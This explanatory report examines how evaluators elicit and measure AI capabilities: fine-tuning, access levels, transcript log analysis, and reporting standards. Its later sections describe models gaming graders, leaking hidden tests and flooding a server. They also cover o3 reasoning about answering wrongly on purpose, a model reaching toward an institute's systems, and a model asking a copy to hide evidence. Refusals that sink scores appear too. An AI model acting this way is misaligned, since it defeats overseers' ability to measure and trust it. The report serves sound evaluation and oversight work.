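Redwood Research gives the example of a developer who worries that a model could behave well during safety tests and switch to harmful behaviour when it sees the year 2024 in a prompt. If the developer trains the model to do exactly this, the model will probably learn to, but GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, probably would too. The result therefore doesn't show whether the model would have done it without that training. Making the training tasks less like the test tasks reduces this problem, but makes it easier for a model to hold back only on the test tasks.

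The guidance covers only the crudest form of this problem, in which the model learns the answers. METR says that nobody should train a model on solutions to the test tasks. An evaluator who suspects that a model has memorised a task should look for specific evidence before excluding the task, such as the model quoting long passages of a published solution or scoring highly while showing little understanding. A high score alone is not enough. NIST asks evaluators to avoid overlap between training and test data, and to measure any that exists.

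An evaluator can follow all of these rules and still teach a general skill. She has a few ways to find out:

- **Count the examples.** If ten demonstrations produce most of the gain, the model probably had the ability already, because ten examples can show what a good answer looks like but can't contain much expertise. If the gain needs 10,000, much of it is probably new learning.
- **Check what the examples contain.** If she trains the model on flaws in web servers and it gets better at finding flaws in email software, some of the knowledge it uses must have come from its earlier training.
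- **Train a weaker model on the same data.** If it gains as much as the stronger one, the examples probably did most of the work.

In this invented example of the comparison with a weaker model, the evaluator uses the same 500 training examples on both models:

| | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model under test | 20% | 50% | 30 points |
| Weaker model, if the examples mostly taught the skill | 5% | 33% | 28 points |
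| Weaker model, if the examples mostly revealed it | 5% | 9% | 4 points |

The comparison isn't conclusive, because a stronger model may learn faster from the same examples. If the weaker model gains 4 points, the stronger model's 30-point gain could reflect hidden ability, faster learning or both.

The importance of the difference between teaching a model and unlocking it depends on the attacker. If a developer publishes the weights, an attacker can do both, so the developer needs to know how dangerous the model could become either way. The important question is then whether the attacker could get the training data. If the evaluator wrote her examples with a government laboratory's help, she has measured what the laboratory's staff could do with the model, which is far more than a lone criminal could do.

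The fine-tuning data also affect the marginal risk. If the examples contain a full protocol for growing a pathogen, an attacker who has them needs the model less, so attributing the whole gain to the model would overstate the harm it adds.

If a developer keeps a model on its own servers and offers no fine-tuning service, outside users can only draw out skills the model already has. An evaluator who fine-tunes such a model should therefore try hard to separate the skills she taught it from those she revealed, since users might be able to reach only the latter with a clever prompt.

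### Access, cost and dangerous data

Opponents of a requirement also have practical objections, beginning with access. Charnock and colleagues sort the access that an outside evaluator might receive into three levels, each of which includes everything in the one before:

| Level | Access to the model | Fine-tuning | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | *Black-box*: querying the model, including unfinished versions and a "helpful-only" version without training to refuse harmful requests | None | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
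| AL2 | *Grey-box*: also the probabilities the model gives to each token, and control over how it picks them | On the evaluator's own data, without a filter | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | *White-box*: also full access to the model's internal activity | With a loss function of the evaluator's choice | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the results |

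A *loss function* is the measure of error that training tries to reduce, so an evaluator who can choose it controls what the model is trained to do as well as the data it is trained on. At AL2, she can only supply the data. The lack of a filter matters because a service that screens uploads for harmful content would reject the examples she needs.

The levels also show that evaluators can do a lot without fine-tuning. Many of the failures that METR would fix with a little training are refusals, which the helpful-only version at AL1 mostly removes. Redwood Research points out that developers can test many abilities with one helpful-only model, whereas they would have to fine-tune separately for each dangerous task. Redwood thinks that prompting a helpful-only model is probably enough if the developer can show that it isn't deliberately underperforming. But the code-writing result in *The Elicitation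 Game* casts doubt on this, since prompting can also fail on models that aren't deliberately underperforming.

Charnock and colleagues argue that AL2 is "clearly within reach" of the leading companies. OpenAI has already let outsiders fine-tune its models on their own data. White-box access is more speculative because outside evaluators had not yet tried it on a closed model when the paper appeared in January 2026.

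Companies have some reason for caution. The examples an evaluator uses, and any ways she finds around the safeguards, could help an attacker if they leaked. Token probabilities can reveal details of the model's design. A company can limit these risks by keeping the weights on its own servers and giving evaluators temporary accounts with only the access they need. According to the paper, the remaining risk at AL2 is small.

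Time may be a bigger obstacle than secrecy. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI says that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. To use fine-tuning in a week, an evaluator would have to prepare data, train the model, fix any problems with the training, retrain the model and run the test. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators usually need more time to benefit from deeper access, so adding fine-tuning to a one-week evaluation would help them very little.

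A protocol can avoid much of the access problem by requiring the developer to do the fine-tuning, since the developer has the weights, the computers and the staff. But the developer has an interest in a low score, so an outsider should check its work. At a minimum, the outsider would need to know whether the developer tested a fine-tuned version and how it trained that version. Ideally, the outsider would test that version too.

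A stronger objection is that good examples take a lot of work to produce. At a minute each, the 8,947 ratings behind METR's reward model would have taken about 150 hours. Expert demonstrations take far longer. If a demonstration of a difficult hacking task takes three hours, 200 of them would occupy one expert for 15 weeks, well beyond the month that METR hoped its whole procedure would take. Redwood Research suggests that people can keep up with a capable model by spending, for example, a week on a step that the model produces in five minutes. That may give better training data, but it would take even more time.

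The developer can reuse its examples for later models, which spreads the work of making them over several models. It can also skip fine-tuning where the result couldn't change its decision, such as when the unmodified model is already above the danger threshold. Fine-tuning is most useful when a model has scored somewhat below the threshold and the developer wants to rely on that score.

Finally, an evaluator who trains a model to be dangerous is left with a dangerous model and dataset. Worked examples on producing nerve agents would be worth stealing whatever the test showed. NIST tells developers to aim for accuracy while avoiding harm from the measurement itself, and it recommends harmless stand-ins for some test tasks. An evaluator could also use harmless training data, such as protocols for a harmless virus that demands similar laboratory skills. The score may then be too low, since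 an attacker could train on the dangerous material. For the few abilities where this would matter, the developer could have a small team fine-tune on the dangerous material using isolated computers, then delete the fine-tuned weights.

### Rules that depend on the threat

These objections are good reasons not to make every evaluator fine-tune every model, but they don't justify leaving the choice entirely to the evaluator. Several proposals make it depend on the circumstances. Charnock and colleagues report one from the AI Evaluator Forum, whose AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. Others follow from reasons that METR and Redwood Research give for elicitation in general:

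| Circumstance | What follows | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Users can fine-tune the model | Outside evaluators should be able to as well | AI Evaluator Forum |
| The developer publishes the weights | Fine-tuning access is especially valuable | Charnock and colleagues |
| The new model is much more capable than the last | AL2 access, which includes fine-tuning, may be suitable | Charnock and colleagues |
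| Someone could steal the weights | The test has to allow for fine-tuning by the thieves | METR's reasons for elicitation |
| The developer can't rule out deliberate underperformance | It should fine-tune the model on the dangerous ability itself | Redwood Research |

The rule that requires fine-tuning when users can fine-tune the model is the easiest to defend. Under it, evaluators do only what customers will do anyway, and anyone can check whether it applies by looking at what the company sells. The case is even clearer for open-weight models, and OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss show that a large developer can do this fine-tuning before release.

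The rule about theft is harder to apply. METR reasons that fine-tuning is not a concern if there are strong guarantees against theft of the model's weights, but few developers could give such a guarantee against every attacker. Under a strict reading, the rule would therefore apply to nearly every advanced model.

NIST's misuse draft offers a way to narrow a fine-tuning requirement, although NIST doesn't connect fine-tuning with weight theft. NIST asks developers to assess who might try to steal the weights and how skilled they are, to consider malicious employees, and to consider hiring penetration testers to see how hard a theft would be. If a developer concluded that its security would stop criminal gangs but not a hostile government, it would fine-tune the model as a government laboratory might and test it on the tasks that matter for that threat. To assess the threat from gangs, it could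 rely on prompts and scaffolds.

None of these rules specifies how much fine-tuning is enough, and neither does METR's requirement of a good-faith attempt. An evaluator could train the model on 50 examples, see no improvement and truthfully report that she had fine-tuned it. She could at least train separate copies on 10, 100 and 1,000 examples and publish all three scores, as other evaluators publish scores for several token budgets. If the score were still rising at 1,000 examples, readers would know that an attacker with more data could probably do better.

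## Transcript checks for bugs, cheating and deliberate underperformance

After trying better prompts, larger budgets and perhaps fine-tuning, an evaluator still has to read the transcripts, because the score doesn't show whether that work succeeded or why the agent passed or failed. If the agent fails to crash the program in all ten attempts, it may have reasoned badly, refused, or given up because the debugger was missing. If it succeeds, it may have traced the code properly or found a file containing the answer.

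In October 2025, UK AISI reported that pass rates can leave out a lot about how models perform. Its staff analysed 6,390 transcripts from nine models, each of which had attempted each of 71 hacking tasks ten times. The scores showed steady progress. The newest model from each of two developers solved 55% of the tasks at least once, two to four times as many as models from early 2024.

About 30% of the attempts by one model, labelled B4, ran to around 800 messages, and 95% of the model's messages in them were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 usually entered its refusals through the tool for submitting answers, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. If the refused attempts were spread evenly across the 71 tasks, B4 still made about seven real attempts at each. If they were concentrated on the same tasks, B4 never tried about 21 of them, and its score is not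 evidence of whether it could have solved those.

Other models worked for a while and then stopped. One wrote a farewell that began "My dearest friend" and wrote that it couldn't continue without the program's files. To classify this failure, an evaluator has to check whether the files were missing, which would be a bug in the task, or the model had given up. The institute also found that two models used hardly any hidden reasoning, although staff had set their reasoning effort to high.

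The study didn't establish how many of these problems better prompts or scaffolds would fix. Its staff read only a sample of transcripts and ran their more detailed checks on a subset of tasks.

### Log analysis in seven steps

Evaluators can't closely read thousands of long transcripts, so they increasingly use *log analysis*, which turns transcripts into data they can count. Their main tool is a *scanner*, a program that looks for a particular pattern. It may search for keywords or use a language model with written instructions.

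Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, describe a pipeline based on practice at the UK institute, CAISI, METR and elsewhere. Their running example is a test on Cybench's 40 hacking tasks, with ten attempts at each:

1. **Define the purpose.** Scores were unexpectedly low, and the researchers wanted to know whether they could trust them.
2. **Prepare the logs.** They put the transcripts in a searchable database and removed empty and incomplete runs.
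3. **Explore.** They read some low-scoring runs and found agents that called a step "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few more cases but missed refusals in other words.
4. **Refine the question.** They now asked whether refusals were causing the failures. The signs included explicit refusals and indirect ones, such as drifting to unrelated activities.
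5. **Build a scanner.** A language model read each transcript and chose one of four labels: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal or critical refusal (the agent never attempts the task). In early trials, the scanner sometimes carried on with the hacking task instead of grading it, so the researchers clarified its instructions.
6. **Validate the scanner.** They compared its labels with a researcher's on 400 transcripts. The four-way labels were 99% accurate.
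7. **Use the results.** They counted refusals for each model and could then rerun the affected attempts.

The 99% figure deserves some caution. The paper names GPT-5 as the scanner but attributes the accuracy to Sonnet 4, even though it advises revalidating a scanner whenever the underlying model changes. During validation, the researchers also noticed agents abandoning tasks that they claimed were unsolvable. They added this behaviour to the definition of an indirect refusal and checked the scanner against the same validation set again. This helps improve the scanner, but the second check isn't a clean test of its accuracy. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recommends validating on transcripts that nobody used to refine the scanner's instructions.

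An evaluator also has to check transcripts that the scanner did not flag. Suppose the scanner flags 40 of 1,000 transcripts as refusals and reviewers confirm 36 of them, or 90%. If the reviewers then read 100 of the other 960 and find two more refusals, there are probably about 19 among all the unflagged transcripts, and the scanner has found only about two-thirds of the refusals.

The amount of checking depends on the purpose. According to Kirgis and colleagues, someone looking for a rare, dangerous act, such as deleting a database, can easily dismiss false alarms by hand and should focus on not missing real cases. Someone estimating how much a behaviour affects scores needs to limit both false alarms and missed cases.

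### Faulty tasks

Log analysis can also expose faults in a benchmark. Kirgis and colleagues examined τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent deals with a simulated airline customer. They started with tasks that agents almost never solved, especially those on which more capable agents did relatively worse. They then asked language models whether the agents' answers should have counted as correct, and checked each question by hand.

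Half of the 50 tasks were faulty. Nine had answers that conflicted with the airline policy given to the agent, eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Removing them raised the average score of 13 agents from 20.8% to 40.0%. (The score is the chance that an agent succeeds in all five of five attempts.)

That doubling happens mostly because dropping the faulty tasks halves the number of tasks but removes few successes. If all 50 tasks average 20.8% and the 25 sound ones average 40.0%, the faulty ones must average about 1.6%. The tasks do seem to be faulty, but like METR's search of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's failed runs, this search would mainly find faults that hurt agents. A fair correction requires checking the successful runs just as carefully.

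### Successes that should not count

A model can score too high because it has memorised the answer, because the task has a loophole, or because it found the solution during the test. METR asks for evidence of memorisation, and the task's documentation can supply some of it. If the documentation says that people normally need several rounds of debugging, an agent that writes a working program on the first try has probably seen the solution. If the model has memorised a task, METR tells the evaluator to drop it and reweight the rest, or to write new tasks if the model has memorised several.

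For other suspect successes, the 2024 guidelines are stricter than for suspect failures, because a developer that wants a low score could call every success a fluke. An evaluator may alter and rerun a task only if at least one of two conditions holds:

- The agent or task code has a clear bug, so that the task differs from its specification.
- New trials with people show that the task is now significantly easier than when METR first timed it.

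These rules suit an occasional broken task. They are harder to apply when the agent itself looks for the loophole.

CAISI searched its old transcripts for such cases. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, divide them into *solution contamination*, where the agent obtains information that gives away the answer, and *grader gaming*, where it satisfies the scoring software without doing the intended task. The shares in this table are lower bounds:

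| Benchmark | What the agents did | Runs that succeeded by cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | Looked up newer code containing the repair | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks to pass the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (exploiting known flaws) | Crashed the server without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

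In one of the server cases, GPT-4o was supposed to send a specially formatted request that would trap the server in an endless loop. Instead, it sent random data until the server stopped responding, and the scoring software recorded a success. Flooding a server is an old technique that needs little skill, so the success is almost no evidence of the ability the task was meant to test, though an attacker who wanted the server offline might not care about the difference.

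Failed attempts to cheat were much more common. CAISI found that all the models it checked had tried to guess a Cybench answer on at least one task, but none had succeeded. This is why Kirgis and colleagues recommend first comparing how often a behaviour appears in successful and failed runs. If nearly all the cheating happens in failed runs, it barely inflates the score.

CAISI's *AI models can cheat on evaluations* defines cheating by the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model broke an explicit rule or understood that it was doing something wrong. The UK institute's definition is narrower and covers actions that are outside the task's scope or that the rules forbid. CAISI's definition suits capability tests better, because a shortcut the evaluator didn't intend spoils the measurement even if no rule forbids it.

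In July 2026, UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model the institute had checked had tried to cheat in some of its hacking tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the number of models as five and GPT-5.4's cheating rate as 14.1%. Cheating rates didn't clearly rise or fall with capability. In one test that staff had accidentally made impossible to solve, the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own systems, which set off a security alert.

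UK AISI also tested two low-effort ways to catch cheating, and neither was reliable. When the institute asked models about what they had done, they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their visible reasoning often didn't mention the cheating, and in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway. The institute therefore reviews transcripts by hand, with support from an automated monitor, before it publishes capability results.

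### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

In its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR detected cheating in too many runs to treat as an exception. The rate was higher than for any other public model METR had run with the same basic scaffold. In some runs, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the tests it would have to pass. In another task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

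The 50% time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored those runs, and METR considered none of the three results robust:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose an agent attempts a task six times, succeeding honestly twice, failing honestly once and cheating three times. Its success rate is 33% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if the evaluator discards the cheating runs, and 83% if they count as successes. If it cheats in all six, the rates are 0%, unknown and 100%, respectively. For several of METR's long tasks, discarding the cheating runs left no data at all. Those tasks provide the most information about a strong model, so the interval in the middle row is very wide.

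METR's "standard methodology" counts cheating as failure, which gives the figure of 11.3 hours. This treats every model alike and gives no credit for exploits. But cheating on a run doesn't show that the model would have failed without cheating. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that, taken literally, the figure makes Sol about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable than Claude Mythos. Of the three options, this is the least cautious for a safety decision.

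The other published guidance doesn't settle how to score cheating either. CAISI's three main suggestions, which help evaluators find and prevent cheating, are to review transcripts, to close loopholes and set clear rules, and to agree on what agents may do in each benchmark. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to document a problem, consider rerunning the affected parts and record their response.

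METR's 2024 guidelines come closest to a solution, although they don't cover cheating on this scale. A leak of the hidden tests is a clear bug, so an evaluator could fix the leak and rerun the task. Some of the remaining cheating resembles a spurious failure, because the model skipped the work for reasons that may have nothing to do with its ability. METR thinks the scaffold's prompts and the wording of the instructions affect how often models cheat, so clearer instructions might produce honest attempts. The evaluator would also have to rerun the honest attempts at an affected task, and the model might cheat in a new way.

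Without such reruns, a developer couldn't use these results to show that Sol was below a danger threshold. METR's 2024 rule requires the whole confidence interval to lie below the threshold. Even the most favourable treatment gives an interval that reaches 40 hours, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. METR therefore relied on benchmark scores, including some from OpenAI, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Based on these, it believed that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, and so would not enable fully automated AI research. This is a reasonable judgement, but the long-term trend can't be used to detect a model that departs from it, and some of the scores came from Sol's developer.

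### Models that recognise a test

A model that realises it is being tested may behave differently than it would in use. The Network asks evaluators to report *verbalised evaluation awareness*, where the model writes that it thinks it is in a test, alongside their results and to discuss how it might affect the results' validity. It also warns that a model may be aware without writing so, and says that measuring this is still an open research problem.

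Scanners can look for written signs that a model suspects it is being tested. Dubois and colleagues suggest searching for words such as "test", "scenario" and "roleplay", and for guesses about the evaluation's purpose. One of their example scanners answers yes, no or unsure, quotes the suspicious passage and records whether the remark appears only in the model's reasoning. They also suggest comparing the result with a baseline from real use, which matters because a model debugging software will often write "test" anyway.

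Some clues that a model is being tested come from the test itself. Researchers discovered late that error messages in AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests, displayed a file path containing the word "benchmark". An evaluator can remove a clue like that, but a capture-the-flag exercise is much harder to disguise because searching for a planted flag is a sign of a test.

A model that recognises a test might try harder, cheat or carry on as usual, so awareness alone doesn't show that its score is too low. To show that awareness affected the score, the evaluator would need to run the same tasks with and without the clues that they are tests, and compare the results.

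### Models that underperform on purpose

A model's reasoning sometimes shows that it intends to do badly. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which o3, an OpenAI model, reasoned that it would be penalised for doing too well on physics questions and should "intentionally answer incorrectly". In another case, o3 considered underperforming but answered honestly. An evaluator who saw only the answers would find apparent ignorance in the first case and nothing unusual in the second. One who also read the transcripts would discount the first score and could accept the second, while reporting that o3 had considered underperforming.

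If a model's reasoning shows no sign of deliberate underperformance, evaluators have to look for odd patterns in its results. Dubois and colleagues recommend reading runs in which a model solves hard tasks but fails easier ones. Evaluators could also check whether the odd failures cluster in dangerous subjects. Neither pattern proves intent, because a missing tool or a refusal can produce the same results. The institute also found that models often cheat without mentioning it in their reasoning, so clean reasoning does not prove honest effort.

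METR's optional check with a password-locked model tests the evaluator's procedure, not the model being evaluated. Evaluators could also use the locked model to test their scanners, by seeing whether they flag its runs as suspicious, although a model that deliberately underperforms might hide its abilities differently. Research has found that models can resist elicitation that relies on training, so a model may still be underperforming deliberately even if fine-tuning doesn't improve its results.

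METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's bad behaviour was easy to see. OpenAI had avoided training the model on its visible reasoning, monitored it inside the company and told METR about incidents, including attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR expects that more worrying tendencies would also have shown up. It says it could become more concerned if later models misbehave much less, because they may have learned to avoid detection. Outside evaluators can't tell from a pre-release test whether a model behaves better or just hides its misbehaviour better. To find out, they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

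## What evaluators must report

An evaluator who has checked her transcripts knows which prompts failed, how many attempts ended in refusals, and whether the score was still rising when the tokens ran out. A regulator or customer who wants to rely on the score knows only what she reports. The five documents differ in how much of this information they ask her to report, and to whom.

### METR's two declarations

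METR asks evaluators for a written report at the end of the evaluation. Besides giving the overall results, they should describe why the agent failed in every held-out run that scored below the maximum. They should also list any of METR's red flags that they found, and explain whether each is a concern or how they dealt with it.

A description such as "the agent misread the error message and then tested the wrong function" is easier for a reviewer to check against the transcript than a label such as "real failure". But writing the descriptions adds to the already long work of reading the failed runs.

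The evaluators then make two declarations:

- They know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically.
- They believe that any safety margin they calculated is sufficient, so that their projection won't significantly underestimate what the model can do with more elicitation, scale or time.

METR explains the declaration about easy improvements as a belief that another team is unlikely to improve the held-out score significantly. But an evaluator who stopped after one prompt could truthfully declare that she knows of no easy improvement, even though she would have no grounds for predicting that another team would fail. Evaluators should therefore sign the prediction, preferably with a number for the size of the improvement, since METR doesn't define "dramatically" or "significantly".

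METR suggests having a second team try to improve the score, and also comparing the projection with what the model eventually achieves. Suppose the developer that expected later elicitation to raise its model's horizon from 1.7 to 6.8 hours found, after a year, that a better scaffold got the same model to 9 hours. It would learn that it had needed a multiplier of at least 5.3 instead of 4. That would be too late for the original decision, but a developer with several such comparisons could base its next margin on evidence. It would have to keep a copy of each model after withdrawing it from sale.

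### NIST's records and transparency reports

In the misuse draft, NIST lists documentation for every practice, but gives the items as examples of information that could show a developer followed the practice. A developer that prefers another method can document it in similar detail and explain why it works at least as well.

For capability tests, the draft recommends reporting the tasks, methods and results, a representative subset of the test data, and an analysis of uncertainties and limitations. Developers would also record why they decided that they had adequately managed the risk of a deployment. NIST's documentation for risk assessments includes a comparison of past predictions with the actual impact of similar models already in use, which resembles METR's later check.

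The amount of detail depends on the reader. The public gets regular transparency reports, for example with each major version of a model, that give the methods and results of evaluations in as much detail as possible without endangering public safety. Other developers and companies that build on the model get at least the detail in the documentation lists, where appropriate. Developers may need to restrict the most sensitive material to national security authorities.

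NIST marks one useful item "for internal use", a summary of possible limitations of evaluations, along with any errors the developer has found in its earlier disclosures. If a developer discovered that a broken scaffold had lowered its published score, it would record the error, but NIST doesn't explicitly tell it to correct the public report.

One of the three sections of NIST's draft benchmark guidance, AI 800-2, covers analysing and reporting results. NIST invited comments from people who use evaluation reports, including procurement specialists and business decision-makers. These readers often can't rerun a test, so they depend on the report's contents more than evaluators do.

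### The Network's records and the UK's shared results

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives detailed instructions on records. Its evaluators document:

- every change to the prompt or other parts of the protocol, why they made it and how it affected the results
- the settings they tried and discarded, and the reason for the final choice
- the model version, the company hosting it, and any known details of how that company runs it
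- whether safeguards were on or off, and why, along with any attempts to bypass them
- the number of attempts per task and how they combined them
- the uncertainty of the results, for example as a confidence interval

Evaluators keep full logs, including those of any model that graded the answers, and label each run as debugging, tuning or final. They store the version of the test code with the logs so that someone can later trace a score to the exact test that produced it.

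The list of discarded settings helps readers judge how much luck contributed to a result, as in the example of the twenty prompts. It is also a rough measure of effort, which is useful because the Network doesn't list staff time among the records.

The Network usually tells evaluators to "document" something without specifying who should receive it. It also treats the interpretation of results as out of scope and does not ask for declarations like METR's. An evaluator could therefore document everything the Network asks for without stating whether she thinks another team could do much better. The Network recognises that small evaluators may not be able to do everything, but does not say which items they should prioritise.

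The UK protocol also covers records of failed techniques, but researchers share these only with their colleagues. Publishing them would save outside evaluators from wasting effort on the same techniques.

### A bare score and a fuller report

Both reports in this example are invented. A developer has decided not to publish a model's weights if the model can crash more than 40% of a set of test programs. The developer's bare report reads, "The model scored 24%, well below our threshold of 40%." The fuller report contains the details in the left-hand column.

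| Fuller report (invented) | What a reader can infer |
|---|---|
| We tested the final version with its refusal training removed | The developer tested the model it plans to publish, and safeguards probably had little effect on the score |
| 24% of attempts succeeded (95% interval 19–29%), with five attempts at each of 200 held-out programs | This is the rate for a single attempt, so an attacker who can retry may do better |
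| The success rate was 18% at 2.5 million tokens, 21% at 5 million and 24% at 10 million | The score was still rising when the budget ran out |
| We compared 12 prompts and 3 scaffolds on 100 other programs, where the best combination scored 27% | The 24% isn't just the result of a lucky prompt |
| Two people spent nine working days on elicitation and did no fine-tuning | Someone with the weights could try much more |
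| 40 attempts ended in refusals, and 10 of these succeeded when we reran them with a reworded prompt | Correcting for refusals raises the score only to 25% |
| We expect later elicitation to add at most 10 percentage points | The reader can compare this margin with the other results |

The success rate rose by 3 points with each doubling of the token budget. If this trend continued, a budget of 100 million tokens would add about 10 points, which would use up the safety margin even without a better scaffold or fine-tuning. The top of the confidence interval would then be 39%, just below the threshold. A reader could reasonably conclude from the developer's own figures that it is too early to publish the weights.

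A reader of the bare report can't reach this conclusion. She doesn't even know whether the model succeeded in 24% of attempts or crashed 24% of the programs at least once in several tries. With the fuller report, she still has to trust the developer to be honest, and she would need sample tasks to judge whether crashing these programs is a good stand-in for a real attack.

### STREAM and the reports of three companies

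McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a reporting standard for benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities. They consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. The standard has 28 criteria, each worth one point, or half a point if the report meets only the minimum requirement.

Three of the criteria cover elicitation. A report should identify the exact model version, state which safeguards were active and how the testers adapted to them, and describe the elicitation techniques in sufficient detail. If the developer tested only an earlier version, the report should estimate how much that version's capabilities differ from the released model's. McCaslin and colleagues recommend testing with and without safeguards. They note that models with safeguards have sometimes scored higher than those without, perhaps because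 the training that makes a model "helpful-only" can damage its abilities. An evaluator who tested only a helpful-only version could therefore underestimate a capability.

Other criteria would make METR's declarations more precise by having developers state which scores would rule a dangerous ability in or out, whether they chose those scores before the test, and what evidence would prove their conclusions wrong. Developers would also predict near-term performance and describe notable disagreements about the results.

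STREAM measures only the quality of reporting. A developer could earn full marks for a badly elicited test if it described the test clearly enough for readers to notice the poor elicitation. All the information must be in one document, so a developer gets no credit for a detail that appears only in the original benchmark paper.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three researchers had helped to write the standard. For most tests, two of them graded the report independently, and they gave each company a chance to object. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met in full or in part by at least one report, and the other seven were met by none. No report gave full details of elicitation, an example question,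 or concrete conditions under which the company would abandon its conclusions.

Missing details can change what a reader concludes. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a test of solving problems in virology laboratories, using a version in which the model picks one correct answer from a list. SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran both models on the harder version it recommends, in which they had to find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI stated which format it used, but not that the format might hide an improvement.

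The three reports were among the most detailed of their time, so developers in general probably disclosed less in spring 2025. Companies may have improved since.

### Registering the plan first

Even a detailed report may omit the tests that went badly. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a preregistration procedure with six phases: setting goals, designing the evaluation, planning the project, collecting data, analysing it and drawing conclusions. After the planning phase, the evaluators submit the plan to a repository that records the date, and they can keep it private or publish it. In the final report, they explain every departure from the plan.

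An evaluator can register the rules for elicitation in advance, even though she can't plan each prompt. The rules should cover how many days she will spend, which tasks she will tune on, when she will stop and which score would count as dangerous. If she planned for ten days and stopped after three because a low score suited her, readers would see the change. Carro and colleagues allow departures as long as evaluators explain them, so she could also continue past the tenth day if she found a promising technique then.

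A dishonest evaluator could run the test first and register the plan afterwards. Carro and colleagues argue that publishing the plan discourages this, because reviewers may ask for changes that she can't make to a finished test. They apply the procedure to five existing studies and a hypothetical one, which doesn't test that argument or show how the procedure would work for a team with a week to test a new model.

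### How often academic papers describe elicitation

Companies' model reports are a small part of the literature on what AI can do. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, searched for academic papers on language models published between January 2022 and April 2026. Of 112,303 candidates, 18,574 tested a named model on a task in a field such as medicine, law, coding or education. They could obtain the full text of 4,766 of these, and used a language model to extract the details of each test:

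| Detail in the full text | Share of papers to which it applies |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
| Whether the model's reasoning mode was on | 21.2% |
| Date of the test | 18.4% |
| Whether the model had tools | 5.6% |
| Every applicable setting | 1.2% |

The share of papers that gave every applicable setting rose from 0.6% in 2023 to 3.0% in 2026. Many more people read the abstracts, but only 2.2% of abstracts for papers on models that could reason stated whether the reasoning mode was on. About half of all abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general instead of the model tested.

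The missing dates weakened the audit. Gringras and Salahshoor measured how far the tested models lagged behind the best available at the time, using a capabilities index from the research group Epoch AI. For papers without a date, they assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. This gave a median gap of 10.45 points, somewhat more than the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. In the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model listed in the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Part of the difference may be because more careful researchers both state their dates and use newer models.

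The papers in the audit omit enough information that readers often can't tell whether a result reflects the model's limits or the tester's choices. The audit doesn't show that the results were wrong, or that better elicitation would have changed them. Its search also missed many papers without words such as "GPT" in their titles or abstracts, and most of the full texts weren't available. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI, for journals and funders to require.

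### The limits of disclosure

Some details of elicitation would help attackers more than others. The token budget, the hours worked and the number of prompts tried would be almost useless to them. A general description of a scaffold would help only slightly more, since they can buy good coding agents. But someone with the same model could directly use a prompt that gets past its refusals, or a set of training examples about a pathogen. METR's descriptions of failed runs can be sensitive too. If an evaluator writes that the agent failed at a particular step of an attack only because it lacked one tool, attackers learn which tool to add.

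The danger also depends on how the model is released. If it runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can often block a harmful prompt before publishing the report, but it can't do this if the model's weights are public.

Another drawback of publishing test questions and transcripts is that later models may train on them and score too highly. Reed and colleagues recommend publishing a single example, which gives outsiders a good idea of the test while keeping most of it private.

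McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a developer leave sensitive details out of the public report and give them to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, which then confirms in the report that it has seen them. They also show how to redact part of a sample question. The redacted version hides the pathogen and the genetic change, but readers can still see what kind of answer the test requires and how hard the question is compared with the others.

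These precautions justify withholding some prompts, training data and attack steps, but not most of the omissions in the two audits. A developer doesn't endanger anyone by stating that it ran a test five times, that reasoning was on, or that two people worked on the prompts for nine days. Readers should be sceptical of a developer that cites security as a reason for leaving out such facts.

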